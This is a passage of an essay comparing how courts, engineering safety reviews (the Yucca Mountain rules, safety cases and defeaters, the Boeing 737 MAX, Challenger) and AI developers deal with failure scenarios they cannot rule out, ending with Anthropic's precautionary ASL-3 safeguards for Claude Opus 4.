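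Legislators sometimes depart from this compromise. Ho discusses laws that require a court to presume, once the prosecution has proved certain other facts, that someone who possessed drugs intended to traffic in them. The accused must then prove that he had no such intention. A judge who cannot make up her mind about his purpose must convict him. Ho thinks this compromises the rule of law, because the judge convicts him of trafficking but cannot give as her reason that he trafficked.

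### Whether naming a doubt makes it harder to ignore

Judges have found reasonable doubt so hard to define that some prefer not to try. Sarah Moss offers an explanation in *Knowledge and Legal Proof* (2023). She argues that jurors should convict only if they know that the accused is guilty. Like Lewis, she thinks people can lose knowledge by attending to far-fetched possibilities. On her view, the reasonable doubt standard protects jurors from inflated doubts by reminding them not to consider such possibilities. A judge who illustrates the standard with an example can remove this protection. Moss imagines a judge who tells the jury that governments do sometimes frame people, but that jurors should ignore this possibility. The instruction makes jurors think of a conspiracy even if they had never considered one.

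Mentioning an unreasonable doubt can't by itself make it reasonable. If it could, no judge could truthfully give an example of an unreasonable doubt, but O'Connor did so with the planet of blue cheese. The word "know" also works differently from "beyond reasonable doubt". It sounds odd to say, "I know that he is guilty, but I can't rule out that the government framed him", but not to say that the prosecution has proved guilt beyond reasonable doubt without ruling out such a plot. Moss can reply that naming a doubt only creates a risk that jurors will take it too seriously. This psychological claim could be true whether or not proof requires knowledge.

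Moss finds some support in *Nobles v. State* (1970), a Mississippi burglary case, but the support is weak. The jurors were told that they did not have to "actually know" that the defendant was guilty, as long as they believed it beyond a reasonable doubt. The state's Supreme Court condemned this instruction. Moss thinks the court was right, because the contrast draws attention to doubts that jurors should leave aside. On her account, the instruction would make jurors too reluctant to convict. But the court objected that it was unfair to the defendant, because it was meant to ease the jurors' natural caution. Two years earlier, the same court had said that such an instruction correctly stated an abstract principle of law, though judges would do better not to give it.

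Psychologists have studied the related question of whether jurors can disregard evidence after a judge rules it inadmissible. *The Impact on Juror Verdicts of Judicial Instruction to Disregard Inadmissible Evidence* (Steblay et al., 2006) combined the results of 48 studies with more than 8,000 participants. Inadmissible evidence reliably shifted verdicts in the direction it pointed, and telling jurors to disregard it did not necessarily remove the effect. Jurors were more likely to comply if the judge explained why the evidence was inadmissible.

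*Inadmissible Testimony, Instructions to Disregard, and the Jury* (Kassin and Sommers, 1997) suggests that the kind of explanation matters. In the experiment, mock jurors read about a murder trial. Some learned of a wiretap recording that incriminated the defendant, and the other evidence was weak.

| What mock jurors learned about the recording | Share who voted guilty |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 24% |
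| The judge admitted it | 79% |
| The judge excluded it because the police had obtained it illegally | 55% |
| The judge excluded it because it was barely audible | 24% |

The mock jurors discounted the recording when they had reason to think it worthless, but many of them apparently still used it when they had reason to think it genuine and the judge had excluded it for the sake of fair procedure.

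An instruction to disregard something can increase its influence. In *The University of Chicago Jury Project* (1959), Dale Broeder described mock trials about a car accident. Juries awarded an average of $33,000 when the driver said he had no insurance, and $37,000 when he said he was insured and nobody objected. When his lawyer objected and the judge told the jury to disregard the insurance, the average rose to $46,000.

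These results fit Moss's worry, but they concern information that jurors had reason to believe. In the story the juries heard, the driver was insured. A juror who hears that governments sometimes frame people learns almost nothing about the man on trial, and may find the idea much easier to discard, as the mock jurors did with the barely audible recording. If so, a judge who mentions a far-fetched possibility should explain why it is far-fetched.

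### Why a high probability may not be enough

Moss has a better argument, based on cases in which jurors have only statistical evidence. Her main example comes from the legal scholar Charles Nesson. Twenty-five prisoners are in a yard with a guard. One prisoner hides in a shed while the other 24 kill the guard. The only witness is too far away to tell the prisoners apart, and by the time help arrives, the innocent one has rejoined the rest. Prosecutors pick a prisoner and charge him with murder. The probability that he is guilty is 24/25, or 0.96.

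Gardiner reports that people who put a number on the criminal standard often choose about 0.9 or 0.95, so 0.96 ought to be enough. Comparing the costs of the two possible mistakes gives the same answer. Let p be the probability of guilt, C the cost of convicting an innocent person and A the cost of acquitting a guilty one. Conviction has an expected cost of (1 − p) × C, and acquittal has one of p × A. Conviction is therefore the cheaper choice if

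p > C / (C + A)

The eighteenth-century jurist William Blackstone wrote that it is better for ten guilty people to escape than for one innocent person to suffer. If this means that a false conviction is ten times as bad as a false acquittal, the court should convict when the probability of guilt is above 10/11, or about 0.91. The legal philosopher Larry Laudan, whom Gardiner cites, suggests a much lower threshold for violent crime, between 0.56 and 0.67, because he thinks false acquittals do so much harm there. By the formula, that treats a false conviction as between 1.3 and 2 times as bad as a false acquittal.

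Yet most philosophers and lawyers who discuss the case think the court should not convict the prisoner. If it did, it could convict the other 24 on the same evidence, even though it would know that one of the 25 was innocent. Raising the threshold to 0.99 wouldn't help, because prosecutors could bring the same case against anyone in a yard of 1,000 prisoners with one innocent among them.

Courts also accept evidence that leaves more room for error. Gardiner, in *Legal Evidence and Knowledge*, describes a different attack, in which ten of 100 prisoners take part and a guard some distance away thinks he saw Ryan among them. Suppose the guard had a 90% chance of naming Ryan if Ryan took part, and a 2% chance if he didn't. By Bayes' rule, the probability that Ryan took part is about 83%. A jury might want more than this one identification, but it is the right kind of evidence for a conviction,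 unlike the 96% probability from the other yard.

Moss explains the difference by saying that jurors who have only the statistics don't know that the prisoner is guilty, because they cannot rule out that he is the one who hid in the shed. Lewis's Rule of Resemblance supports her. One prisoner did hide, and the possibility that it was the accused saliently resembles what happened, so the jurors may not properly ignore it.

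In *Probabilistic Knowledge* (2018), Moss argues that anyone who forms a belief about a person from statistics has a moral duty to keep in mind that the person might be an exception. She calls this the rule of consideration. A juror who follows it is attending to a possibility that the statistics cannot rule out, so by Lewis's Rule of Attention the juror lacks knowledge.

Moss extends the account to civil courts, where a claimant usually has to show only that a claim is more likely than not. She thinks that people can know probabilities, so she can require a judge to know that the claim is more likely than not. In an example that Gardiner adapts from L. Jonathan Cohen, a rodeo sells 40 seats but counts 100 spectators, so each spectator has a 60% chance of being a gatecrasher. The rodeo sues some of them, chosen arbitrarily, for getting in without paying. On Moss's view, the judge still doesn't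 know that a particular spectator probably gatecrashed, because that spectator might be much more honest than average.

Smartt (2020), in *Reconsidering the rule of consideration*, argues that Moss's account of legal proof depends crucially on this rule, that there are several reasons to be sceptical of the rule, and that the account may be neither plausible nor attractive without it. Gardiner objects that a fair-minded juror who keeps the exception in mind thereby loses her knowledge, while a prejudiced juror who never thinks of it may keep his. If proof depended on knowledge, the prejudiced juror's failure in his moral duty would make it easier for him to convict.

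The rule also fits badly when the defendant isn't a person. At about one o'clock one morning in 1941, a bus forced Betty Smith to swerve into a parked car in Winthrop, Massachusetts. She could describe the bus only as "a great, big, long wide affair". She sued Rapid Transit because it had the only bus route on the street and had buses scheduled at around that time. The judges ruled against her, partly because a private or chartered bus could also have been using the street. A moral duty to treat a bus company as an individual can hardly have justified their decision. Moss herself allows that profiling a company may be morally different from profiling a person.

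### Sorting doubts by how remote they are

Gardiner thinks the judges in Smith's case were right to ask whether her evidence addressed an important way in which she could be wrong. Gardiner builds her account of all legal proof on this idea. In an ordinary civil case, the evidence must address the most common ways in which such claims turn out to be false. Under the stricter standard that American courts use for matters such as child custody, it must also address less common errors. For a criminal conviction, it must address every reasonable possibility of error. As in her account of risk, evidence can address a possibility without ruling out every version of it, as long as the remaining versions are remote enough.

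Suppose a woman claims that a builder agreed to build her a conservatory. Perhaps she mistook his enthusiasm for agreement, or misremembers how their talks ended. A contract with his signature deals with both possibilities. She might have forged the signature, so for the stricter civil standard she could add testimony from his secretary that the builder said that morning he was going to sign. The secretary might be lying, or the builder might have changed his mind. A criminal court could reasonably want those possibilities addressed too, perhaps by a notary who stamped the document and kept a record of the signing. The notary, the secretary and the woman could still be conspiring, but even a criminal court may disregard that possibility.

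Unlike Lewis, Gardiner holds that merely thinking of a possibility doesn't make it relevant. If it did, a proof could fail whenever an imaginative juror thought of a new story, and succeed again when he forgot it. In her account, relevance depends largely on what tends to happen. If the police in some city often plant drugs on people, jurors have reason to suspect planting even in trials where the officers behaved honestly. Prosecutors can rarely rule it out, so dishonest officers make their honest colleagues' cases harder to prove.

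Gardiner also describes how good evidence can mislead jurors by drawing attention to a remote possibility. In her example, three women accuse a celebrity of sexual violence. Ten years earlier, before he was famous, one of them had told her therapist about the attack and named him. This shows that she did not invent the story recently. It may also lead a juror to wonder whether she has been obsessed with the man for most of her life, which nobody would have thought of otherwise. The therapist's evidence makes such an obsession slightly more probable, but it may still be too improbable to take seriously.

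Her account is less helpful in borderline cases, because she leaves open exactly what makes a possibility remote. People could accept her whole account and still disagree about whether a chartered bus in Winthrop at one in the morning was a remote possibility. Gardiner says statistics can inform the answer but cannot settle it.

*Legal Evidence and Knowledge* gives four reasons to deny that proof requires knowledge. If it did, judges could just ask jurors whether they know, and it would be hard to explain why lawyers have argued for so long about what reasonable doubt means. Civil courts seem to accept less than knowledge. Criminal courts also accept less in one respect, because jurors can follow every rule and convict an innocent person on compelling evidence, whereas nobody can know something false. In another respect criminal courts demand more than knowledge, just as a surgeon can know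 from casual conversation that her neighbour went to Tenerife in 2015 but needs much better evidence about which kidney to remove.

Gardiner therefore explains why the statistics about the prison yard are inadequate without appealing to knowledge. They are inadequate because they cannot distinguish a guilty prisoner from the innocent one. Ho also finds no convincing reason to require knowledge. He asks instead whether one would be justified in believing that the accused is guilty, on the evidence before the court and within the limits the law sets. This standard doesn't depend on a particular judge's feelings, so an anxious judge's groundless worry doesn't count as a reasonable doubt.

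### What a review board can borrow

At the pump review, the person who wants to release the controller is in the prosecutor's position, because she wants the hospital to act on the claim that the controller is sound, and patients will suffer if she is wrong. Like a prosecutor, she should have to answer any doubt that has some support, but not conjecture. The engineer has met her evidential burden by citing the record of similar controllers, and doesn't have to show that the fault is likely. The colleague who worries about surnames has not met his evidential burden.

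One reason for the board to ask for less support than a court would is that it can order a cheap test. Another is that an accused person can often produce some evidence of what happened to him, whereas the engineer has much less access to the controller's software than the manufacturer does.

The board should set its own threshold for confidence rather than borrow the courts', because it has different losses to compare. Courts set a high standard for guilt because they accept some false acquittals in order to avoid false convictions. Before any test, the reviewers were 98% confident that the controller was sound. That would exceed the courts' standard if "beyond reasonable doubt" meant 95%, but it was too little to justify release with $50 million at stake.

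A board can make a worse mistake by treating the controller like a defendant and presuming it sound until somebody proves a fault. A court that presumes innocence lets some guilty people go free to protect innocent people from punishment. A board that presumed controllers sound would let some faulty ones reach patients without protecting anyone's liberty. The board can count the manufacturer's interest in a prompt decision and patients' possible need for the new pumps as reasons against delay, without presuming the controller sound.

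The board also doesn't need to distrust statistics as criminal courts do. It seems unfair to punish a prisoner because of what the others in the yard did, but delaying a controller because of how similar controllers have failed isn't unfair in the same way. If the manufacturer objects that its product is an exception, it can run the two-alarm test and show the hospital the results.

Gardiner's point about dishonest police does apply to manufacturers. If a manufacturer has falsified one test log, reviewers have reason to doubt its other logs, including the honest ones. They might then insist on running the two-alarm test themselves.

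*Reasonable Doubt, Robust Evidential Probability and the Unknown* (2023) adds that proof of guilt requires people to be certain enough that they haven't missed information in the accused's favour. How certain they can be depends partly on whether they have described the competing explanations in enough detail. The same applies to the pump. Reviewers who put the chance of a fault at 0.2% after a thorough test have dealt with most of the ways two alarms could get lost. Reviewers who guessed 0.2% at their first meeting would calculate the same expected loss, but have much more reason to worry about what they have missed.

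## How engineering reviews exclude failure scenarios

Reviewers who worry that they have missed something can at least record which scenarios they considered and why they excluded some, and some industries require this. Engineers who assess nuclear waste repositories list what might happen and exclude some possibilities for stated reasons. Engineers who write safety cases start from the claim that a system is safe enough, and the more demanding methods require them to look for reasons to doubt it.

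### Screening scenarios for a nuclear waste repository

The US Department of Energy once planned to bury nuclear waste under Yucca Mountain in Nevada. Nobody has built the repository, but Part 63 of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's regulations still contains the rules for assessing it. The department has to estimate how much radiation would reach people nearby, up to a million years from now. It begins by listing "features, events and processes" that could affect the estimate, such as a crack in the rock, an earthquake or the slow corrosion of the waste containers.

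The department must leave an item off the list if it estimates that the item has less than one chance in 100 million of occurring per year. It may also leave off likelier items if including them would not significantly change the results for the first 10,000 years. A companion rule requires it to give a technical basis for including or excluding specific items. The limits are the same in FindLaw's copy of the rule, current to January 2025, and in the Code of Federal Regulations' *Limits on performance assessments* (2010), which incorporates an amendment of March 2009. The companion rule has the same wording on FindLaw and in CustomsMobile's *Requirements for performance assessment*, a copy checked in February 2026.

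A fixed yearly probability limit can exclude much less remote possibilities when an assessment covers a longer period. The NRC earlier described its limit as one chance in 10,000 over 10,000 years. This equals one in 100 million per year, the rate also used in the Environmental Protection Agency's matching standard in the Code of Federal Regulations (2013). But the assessment now covers a million years, and an event at that rate has nearly a 1% chance of happening in that time.

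As with any probability threshold, an event above the limit can also be split into narrower events that each fall below it. The department put the chance that a volcano would cut through the repository at about 1.7 in 100 million per year, so the volcano stayed on the list. If the department had divided volcanoes into two equally likely kinds, each would have been below the limit. The rule doesn't specify how broadly to define an event, so the regulator has to watch for events defined narrowly to get under the limit.

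When the department assesses groundwater contamination, or what would happen if someone accidentally drilled into the waste, it must also exclude anything with less than one chance in 100,000 per year. It would therefore leave out the volcano, which it has to include when estimating people's overall exposure.

The NRC settles some questions about the distant future by stipulation. The department must consider climate change after the first 10,000 years, but it may treat the later climate as constant, and the NRC gives a range of 10 to 100 mm a year for the water seeping through the rock. The department and its critics accept a constant climate as a premise of the assessment, much as Bratman describes people accepting things for practical purposes. They can then argue about the containers without having to believe that the climate will stay the same for most of a million years.

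If the hospital used this procedure for its pump, the limit of one in 100 million would be far too low to exclude either fault. The second reason for exclusion would be more useful. Counting the surname fault would not change the decision about a delay, so the board could leave it out, but it could not leave out the double alarm for that reason. The board would also have to write down its reasons. Someone could later check a reason such as "Similar controllers show no such fault, and even a much higher estimate would not justify a delay", but could check "No evidence" only if the board added where it looked.

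Because the department must have a technical basis for leaving a scenario out, a critic of the repository doesn't have to show that a volcano will erupt there. If she shows that the department's estimate is unsound, the department loses its reason for leaving the volcano out.

### Three kinds of doubt about a safety case

A safety case is a structured argument, with evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. It breaks a broad claim, such as "the pump is safe on this ward", into narrower and narrower claims until evidence can support them directly. *Incremental Assurance Through Eliminative Argumentation* (Diemert, Goodenough and colleagues, 2023) lists several safety standards that require such arguments, including ISO 26262 for cars.

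Engineers need the argument because testing alone often can't show that a system is safe enough. *Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Cases* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2024) gives the example of passenger aircraft, whose critical systems should fail catastrophically no more than about once in a billion hours. If engineers know only that a system has run for some number of hours without failing, they can give it only about a 50% chance of running that long again without failing. To support the required rate by testing alone, they would have to run it for around 115,000 years.

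Engineers call a reason to doubt such an argument a defeater. *Toward a Theory of Assurance Case Confidence* (Goodenough, Weinstock and Klein, 2012) explains three kinds of defeater using the argument "Harry was born in Bermuda, so Harry is a British citizen". The corresponding argument for the pump is "the test log shows no lost alarms, so the controller keeps both alarms when two arrive in the same second".

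| Kind of defeater | What would be wrong | Doubt about Harry | Doubt about the pump |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rebutting | The claim is false | He renounced his citizenship | A nurse saw the controller lose a pair of alarms |
| Undermining | The evidence is wrong | He was born in London | The technicians tested an older version of the software |
| Undercutting | The claim doesn't follow from the evidence | His parents were foreigners who had not settled in Bermuda | The test never sent two alarms in the same second |

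Only a rebutting defeater shows that the claim is false. If Harry was born in London, he may well be British, but not because he was born in Bermuda. Similarly, a reviewer who discovers that the technicians tested old software has shown that the log gives the board little reason to lower its 2% estimate, but not that the new software loses alarms. The 2% estimate is still high enough to justify a delay.

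Undercutting defeaters are the easiest to miss, because the evidence can be accurate. Bloomfield and Rushby retell a story from the Second World War, when the US Army Air Force counted bullet holes in planes that had returned from combat. There were 1.73 holes per square foot in the fuselage and 1.11 in the engine, so the fuselage seemed to need more armour. The statistician Abraham Wald realised that planes hit heavily in the engine had probably crashed and so were missing from the count, and he advised putting the armour where there were few holes. Bloomfield and Rushby therefore want engineers to state separately what they measured and what they conclude from it, and to justify the step between the two.

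### Counting the doubts that reviewers have removed

Goodenough and colleagues use defeaters, which are reasons to doubt a claim, to measure confidence in it. Their method, now called eliminative argumentation, draws on Francis Bacon's idea that people should support a theory by eliminating such reasons, and on L. Jonathan Cohen's later development of that idea. If reviewers identify n defeaters and eliminate i of them, their confidence is "i out of n". This is not a probability, so "0 out of 4" means that they haven't eliminated any defeaters yet, not that the claim is false.

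Goodenough, Weinstock and Klein, in *Eliminative Induction*, apply the method to the claim that the markings on a medical device's keypad are unambiguous. The evidence is that experts reviewed the design and found no ambiguities, and that the logs show no user errors. They raise six doubts:

- The experts may have reviewed an old design.
- The review may have been deficient.
- The logs may be inaccurate.
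- There may have been too few trials.
- The users may have been untypical.
- The conditions of use may have been untypical.

In their example, the reviewers remove the first four, so their confidence is 4 out of 6.

This number depends on how people list the doubts, as Goodenough and colleagues show with a small computer program. The program has two routes through four blocks of code, one using blocks 1, 2 and 4 and the other using blocks 1, 3 and 4. The programmers want to rule out errors that would show up whenever a faulty block runs, and they run one successful test along the first route. The test removes 3 out of 4 doubts if they list one for each block, but 1 out of 2 if they list one for each route. In both cases, nobody has run block 3.

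More careful reviewers can also get a worse score, since a reviewer who thinks of a single doubt and removes it gets a perfect one. Goodenough and colleagues add three doubts about whether the test report is reliable and one about the inference. They can remove only the last, by proof, so the score falls from 3 out of 4 to 4 out of 8, even though the program is no worse.

The count also treats all doubts as equal. Suppose a hospital board lists ten doubts about a controller, one about the double alarm and nine minor ones about labels and cables. If the board removes only the nine minor doubts, it scores 9 out of 10. If it removes only the doubt about the double alarm, it scores 1 out of 10, although its patients are probably much safer. Goodenough and colleagues acknowledge that defeaters differ in likelihood and importance, and that people can't compare scores between differently structured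 arguments.

They still prefer the count of doubts to a probability for some purposes. If each of the program's four blocks has a one-in-a-thousand chance of an error, the program has a 99.6% chance of being free of errors before testing and 99.9% afterwards. They find it more informative to say that the test removed three of the four doubts. The programmers then know what to test next, but someone deciding whether to rely on the program also needs to know that the remaining chance of an error is one in a thousand, and how serious an error would be.

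In *Eliminative Induction*, Goodenough and colleagues say that the score isn't very interesting and that they care mainly about the doubts that remain. The list of doubts is useful, but the score shouldn't be used as a pass mark. As Diemert and colleagues point out, though, listing doubts only shifts the question from whether the evidence supports the claim to whether anyone has overlooked a doubt. The students who saw a shortened fault tree also had difficulty judging whether anything was missing.

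### Assurance 2.0 and the doubts that remain

Bloomfield and Rushby have developed a stricter method called Assurance 2.0. Under this method, an assurance case is good enough when its developers have considered all credible doubts so thoroughly that they are confident no remaining doubt could change the decision. Bloomfield and Rushby call such a case indefeasible, a term from the theory of knowledge. The developers don't have to remove every doubt, but they must identify the ones that remain and show that these don't matter.

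*Defeaters and Eliminative Argumentation In Assurance 2.0* (Bloomfield, Netkachova and Rushby, 2024) describes a method in which anyone can record a doubt about any part of an assurance argument, even one as vague as "I think there is something wrong here". Until someone investigates the doubt, the claim it concerns and every claim that depends on it, including the main one, count as unsupported, and nobody can close the assurance case. If the investigation confirms the doubt, the engineers must change the argument, and perhaps the system. If it refutes the doubt, the claim regains its support, and the record stays in the file for the next person who has the same worry. The engineers can also knowingly accept the doubt as a residual doubt.

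Suppose an electrician argues that a light he installed works because the bulb, the switch and the wiring are all in order. Someone objects that these parts may soon fail. The electrician shows that the bulb is a long-lasting LED, but he has no answer yet for the switch or the wiring. The claim that the light is satisfactory therefore remains unsupported, even though it is shining. He could investigate further, or claim only that the light works today.

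This resembles Lewis's Rule of Attention in that simply raising a doubt weakens the claim, but the effect is easier to reverse. If the colleague's worry about surnames went into the pump's safety case, the board could not ignore it, but could close the case by recording a good reason to dismiss it, such as that the controller never receives the nurses' names.

Before reviewers accept a residual doubt, Bloomfield and Rushby expect them to consider how likely they are to be wrong that it is harmless, and what the worst result would be if they were. If this risk is above a threshold for concern, reviewers must remove or reduce it. Doubts below the threshold may still add up, as three small faults in the pump's controller would, so reviewers must also keep track of how many there are, because ten might be acceptable when a hundred would not be. Reviewers may treat doubts of one kind as negligible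 only if many of them together would still be trivial.

A case that meets the standard can still be wrong. Rushby (2020), in *The Indefeasibility Criterion for Assurance Cases*, relates confidence in a case to the chance of failure. Let f be the reviewers' credence that the software has no faults, and q the chance that it fails on any one flight if it does have faults. Then the probability of n flights without a failure is

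f + (1 − f) × (1 − q)ⁿ

If f is 0.9, this never falls below 90%, however many flights there are. But if regulators approve ten types of aircraft with that much confidence, they should expect about one to have faults. Rushby therefore combines the argument with evidence from test flights and early service, which makes the second term larger for the flights still to come.

### Who decides which doubts are credible

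This standard depends largely on the word "credible", and no formula settles which doubts are credible. Reviewers can more easily judge whether a doubt could change the decision, because they can suppose that the doubt is correct and work out what they would do. They can often do this even if they disagree about how likely it is to be correct.

Rushby expects critics to complain that his standard would encourage reviewers to invent endless objections. He replies that the standard helps to exclude "nuisance" defeaters. As a case nears completion, its developers will have answered most credible objections, so they can quickly show that a new one repeats an old one or fails for a similar reason. During development, he relies on good engineering management to check whether proposed defeaters are relevant and worth including.

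This is reasonable if the managers have no strong interest in the answer, but they often do. The people who know a system best usually work for the company that wants to sell it. Even without a financial interest, they may have stopped taking doubts seriously. Diemert and colleagues cite the safety case for the Nimrod, a British military aircraft that crashed in Afghanistan in 2006. The investigation found that everyone involved had assumed the aircraft was "safe anyway" because the fleet had flown for 30 years, and they wrote the safety case to document what they thought they knew.

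Bloomfield and Rushby advise developers to raise doubts deliberately, and they give assessors a separate role, with the option of commissioning their own analyses. A board could go a little further and prevent anyone who would gain from a release from dismissing a doubt alone. The engineer who raised the double alarm should at least see the reason for dismissing it and be able to respond. She should not have a veto, because she may be too attached to her own idea.

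### The Boeing 737 MAX

Boeing added software called MCAS to the 737 MAX to make it handle more like earlier 737s. When the angle between the wing and the oncoming air became too steep, MCAS moved the horizontal tail to push the nose down. It used only one of the plane's two angle sensors at a time. On a Lion Air flight in October 2018, the sensor gave a false reading, MCAS repeatedly pushed the nose down, and the plane crashed into the Java Sea. An Ethiopian Airlines 737 MAX crashed in a similar way in March 2019. The two crashes killed 346 people.

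According to the final report of the US House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure (2020), a Boeing engineer asked in 2015, more than two years before the first 737 MAX crash, whether MCAS was vulnerable to the failure of a single sensor or whether something checked the reading. Nothing checked it, and in 2016 Boeing extended MCAS to lower speeds and let it move the tail by up to 2.5 degrees at a time instead of 0.6.

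Boeing's engineers considered the possibility that MCAS would activate by mistake, but gave it a severity rating that made it acceptable for the system to rely on a single sensor. Under American certification, no single failure may lead to a "catastrophic" result, however improbable the failure is. Boeing rated an unwanted activation in normal flight as "major", two grades lower, because it assumed that pilots would recognise the problem and correct it quickly. The guidance it relied on gave pilots about four seconds to respond.

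Boeing had evidence against this assumption. The House committee reported that in 2012 a Boeing test pilot in a simulator took more than ten seconds to respond to an unwanted activation and found the result catastrophic. The committee also found that Boeing had not shared this with the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which had to certify the plane.

The evidence for the assumption was weaker than it looked. The US National Transportation Safety Board explained in 2019 that Boeing's simulator tests had moved the tail without reproducing the sensor failure that could cause it to move. In the accidents, the faulty sensor also shook the pilots' controls, as if the plane were about to stall, and set off other warnings about speed and altitude. The tests therefore didn't measure how pilots would deal with a moving tail amid several misleading alarms, which Boeing needed to know.

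Recording defeaters in a safety case could have caught both problems. The ten-second response was a rebutting defeater for the claim that pilots would always react in time. The missing alarms were an undercutting defeater for the inference from the simulator to a real flight. Under Assurance 2.0, either defeater would have left the claim unsupported. Nobody could have accepted them as residual doubts, because slower pilot responses would have changed the rating and ruled out the single sensor. The repository rules also require considering alternative models that fit the available data, which for MCAS would have meant repeating the analysis with pilots who took ten seconds to respond.

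Counting doubts might not have helped, because one slow response could have appeared as a single remaining doubt after Boeing had removed many others. No procedure would have worked if the people who knew about it had left it out. The FAA had delegated much of the certification work to Boeing employees, so an independent reviewer might never have seen the slow response.

Rushby writes that MCAS "appears to have violated every principle and process of safety engineering". But Indonesia's transport safety investigators found in their 2019 report on the Lion Air crash that Boeing's assumptions about pilots were consistent with industry guidelines. Those assumptions turned out to be wrong, and they were part of why people judged a single sensor acceptable. If the investigators are right, reviewers could have followed the accepted guidance on reaction times and still excluded the scenario. To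 include it, they would have had to question the guidance itself.

After the first crash, the scenario was no longer hypothetical. The House committee reported that an FAA analysis in December 2018 predicted about 15 more fatal crashes over the life of the fleet if Boeing did not fix MCAS. The FAA had told airlines to remind pilots of the runaway stabilizer procedure, and it let the planes keep flying while Boeing worked on the software. It knowingly accepted the risk for what it expected to be a limited period, and the second crash happened during that period.

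### The *Challenger* launch

On the evening of 27 January 1986, engineers at Morton Thiokol, which made the space shuttle's solid rocket boosters, advised NASA not to launch *Challenger* the next morning. Rubber rings sealed the joints between sections of each booster, and the engineers feared that cold would make the rubber too stiff to seal in time. Overnight temperatures were forecast to fall below freezing. The engineers recommended waiting until the seals were at least 53°F, their temperature on the coldest previous launch. NASA's managers challenged this advice, and Thiokol's managers withdrew it. *Challenger* broke apart 73 seconds after lift-off, killing all seven people on board.

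The presidential commission on the accident, chaired by William Rogers, published a report that June describing what people already knew. Hot gas had damaged the seals on several earlier flights, and on the coldest of those flights it had got past some of them. In a bench test, a compressed seal at 75°F regained contact with the metal in 2.4 seconds, while one at 50°F had not done so after ten minutes. NASA had also classified the joint as a part that had no reliable backup and could destroy the shuttle if it failed.

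The engineers could not show at what temperature the seals would become unsafe. NASA's managers pointed out that gas had also got past a seal on a flight at 75°F, so temperature did not seem to explain the damage. When Thiokol reversed its advice against launching, it noted that the temperature data were not conclusive. That was true, but it was a weak reason to launch, since the data did not show that the seals would work either.

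The comparison also left out the flights without damage. The commission found heat damage to the seals on only three of the 20 flights at 66°F or above, but on all four flights at 63°F or below. If temperature had made no difference, the chance that the four coldest flights would all be among the seven with damage would have been only about one in 300. That figure somewhat overstates the evidence, because the commission drew the dividing line after the accident. Still, anyone could have made the comparison beforehand, and the planned launch was much colder than any of the 24 flights.

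Witnesses also told the commission that the burden of proof had been reversed. Normally, a contractor had to satisfy NASA that its boosters were ready to fly. Roger Boisjoly, one of the engineers, testified that this time the engineers had to prove beyond doubt that launching was unsafe. Robert Lund, Thiokol's vice-president for engineering, supported them at first. During a private discussion, a senior colleague told him to take off his engineering hat and put on his management hat. Lund later testified that they had tried to prove that the motor wouldn't work, and couldn't.

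NASA's usual burden of proof would have made the uncertainty about cold seals a reason to wait, but NASA reversed that burden and treated the uncertainty as a reason to launch. The person in charge can reverse the burden without announcing it, by asking "Can you prove it will fail?" instead of "How do we know it will work?" The chair of the pump review would do the same if he told the engineer to produce a lost alarm or withdraw her objection.

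Even if people who raise a doubt must first offer some support for it, as in a criminal court, Thiokol's engineers had offered bench tests, damaged seals and a mechanism, far more than the hospital's engineer has. Waiting for a warmer day would also have been a small loss compared with losing a shuttle and its crew.

A written technical basis for excluding the effect of cold on Challenger's seals would probably have exposed the problem, because NASA had no successful flights at the forecast temperature to cite. In a safety case, the claim that the seals would hold at that temperature would have rested on evidence from warmer flights. The temperature difference is an undercutting defeater, a reason to doubt that the evidence supports the claim. Under Assurance 2.0, the case would have stayed open until someone tested the seals in the cold or the weather changed.

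NASA already had a procedure for recording such doubts, but it didn't help. The seals were on a list of critical items and had a formal waiver because they lacked a reliable backup. In 1985, after further damage, a manager placed a constraint on launches and then waived it flight after flight. The commission found that the officials who made the final decision did not know about the seals' recent history, Thiokol's original advice or the engineers' continuing opposition. Calling a doubt "residual" would have made no difference if its record had stayed at the same level of management. The people responsible for a launch need to see the doubt and accept it themselves.

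### Judging a review after the event

Once investigators know what went wrong, they can easily find the neglected warning. On the morning of the *Challenger* launch, engineers at another contractor, Rockwell, worried that ice on the launch pad might break off and damage the shuttle. They told NASA they could not assure that it was safe to launch. NASA launched anyway, and the ice did not cause the accident. If the seals had held, few people would remember the warning about the seals or the one about the ice.

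A sensible board will sometimes set aside a scenario that then occurs. Suppose a hospital sets aside 300 separate possible faults over several years, each of which has a one-in-a-thousand chance of being real and would cost $50 million if it were. The chance that at least one is real is about 26%, and if one is, an investigator may well find a memo describing it. But if each fault would have needed its own $200,000 delay, the hospital would have spent $60 million to avoid an expected loss of $15 million. It was right to set them aside, and the investigator should also examine the other 299 memos.

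The warnings about MCAS and the seals still look strong by this standard. In both cases, people had test results that pointed to the danger, knew that a failure could be fatal, and had a practical way to reduce the risk, by using the second sensor or waiting for warmer weather. An investigator can establish all of this from documents written before anyone died. Counting the equally well-supported warnings that came before safe flights is harder, because accident investigators seldom have a reason to look for them.

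## How AI developers treat failure scenarios they cannot rule out

Before releasing a model, some AI developers now test whether it could help someone make a biological weapon, for example, or break into well-defended computers. If the tests cannot rule this out, they treat the model as if it could and add the safeguards that a dangerous model would need, even if nobody has proved, or believes, that it is dangerous. NASA normally followed a similar rule, expecting a contractor to show that its boosters were ready to fly.

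### Safeguards against an unconfirmed danger

Anthropic gives stronger protection to any of its models that reaches a capability threshold the company has set. It also gives that protection to a model it has not yet determined is "sufficiently far below" the threshold, as it did when it released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025. The protection, called AI Safety Level 3, is a set of measures to stop people from using a model to make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, and to stop thieves from copying the model.

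Anthropic had concluded that its previous model, Claude Sonnet 3.7, did not need AI Safety Level 3 protections. According to *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025), the company prepared them anyway because it thought its next models were increasingly likely to reach the threshold for needing them. It had not settled whether Claude Opus 4 reached that threshold, so it put the protections into effect without having to believe that the model needed them. They included programs that read requests and answers and block dangerous ones, and more than 100 security controls, including a limit on how fast data can leave the company's computers. Anthropic said it might remove or adjust the protections if further testing put the model below the threshold.

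Anthropic also said it had ruled out the need for the next level of protection, Level 4, for Opus 4. *Anthropic is quietly backpedalling on its safety commitments* points out that the company had not publicly defined Level 4, despite promising in 2023 to do so by the time it reached Level 3. A spokesperson replied that the 2023 policy was outdated and that Anthropic had since changed how the levels worked. Outsiders could not check Anthropic's claim without knowing what Level 4 was for, though its staff may have known exactly what they were ruling out.

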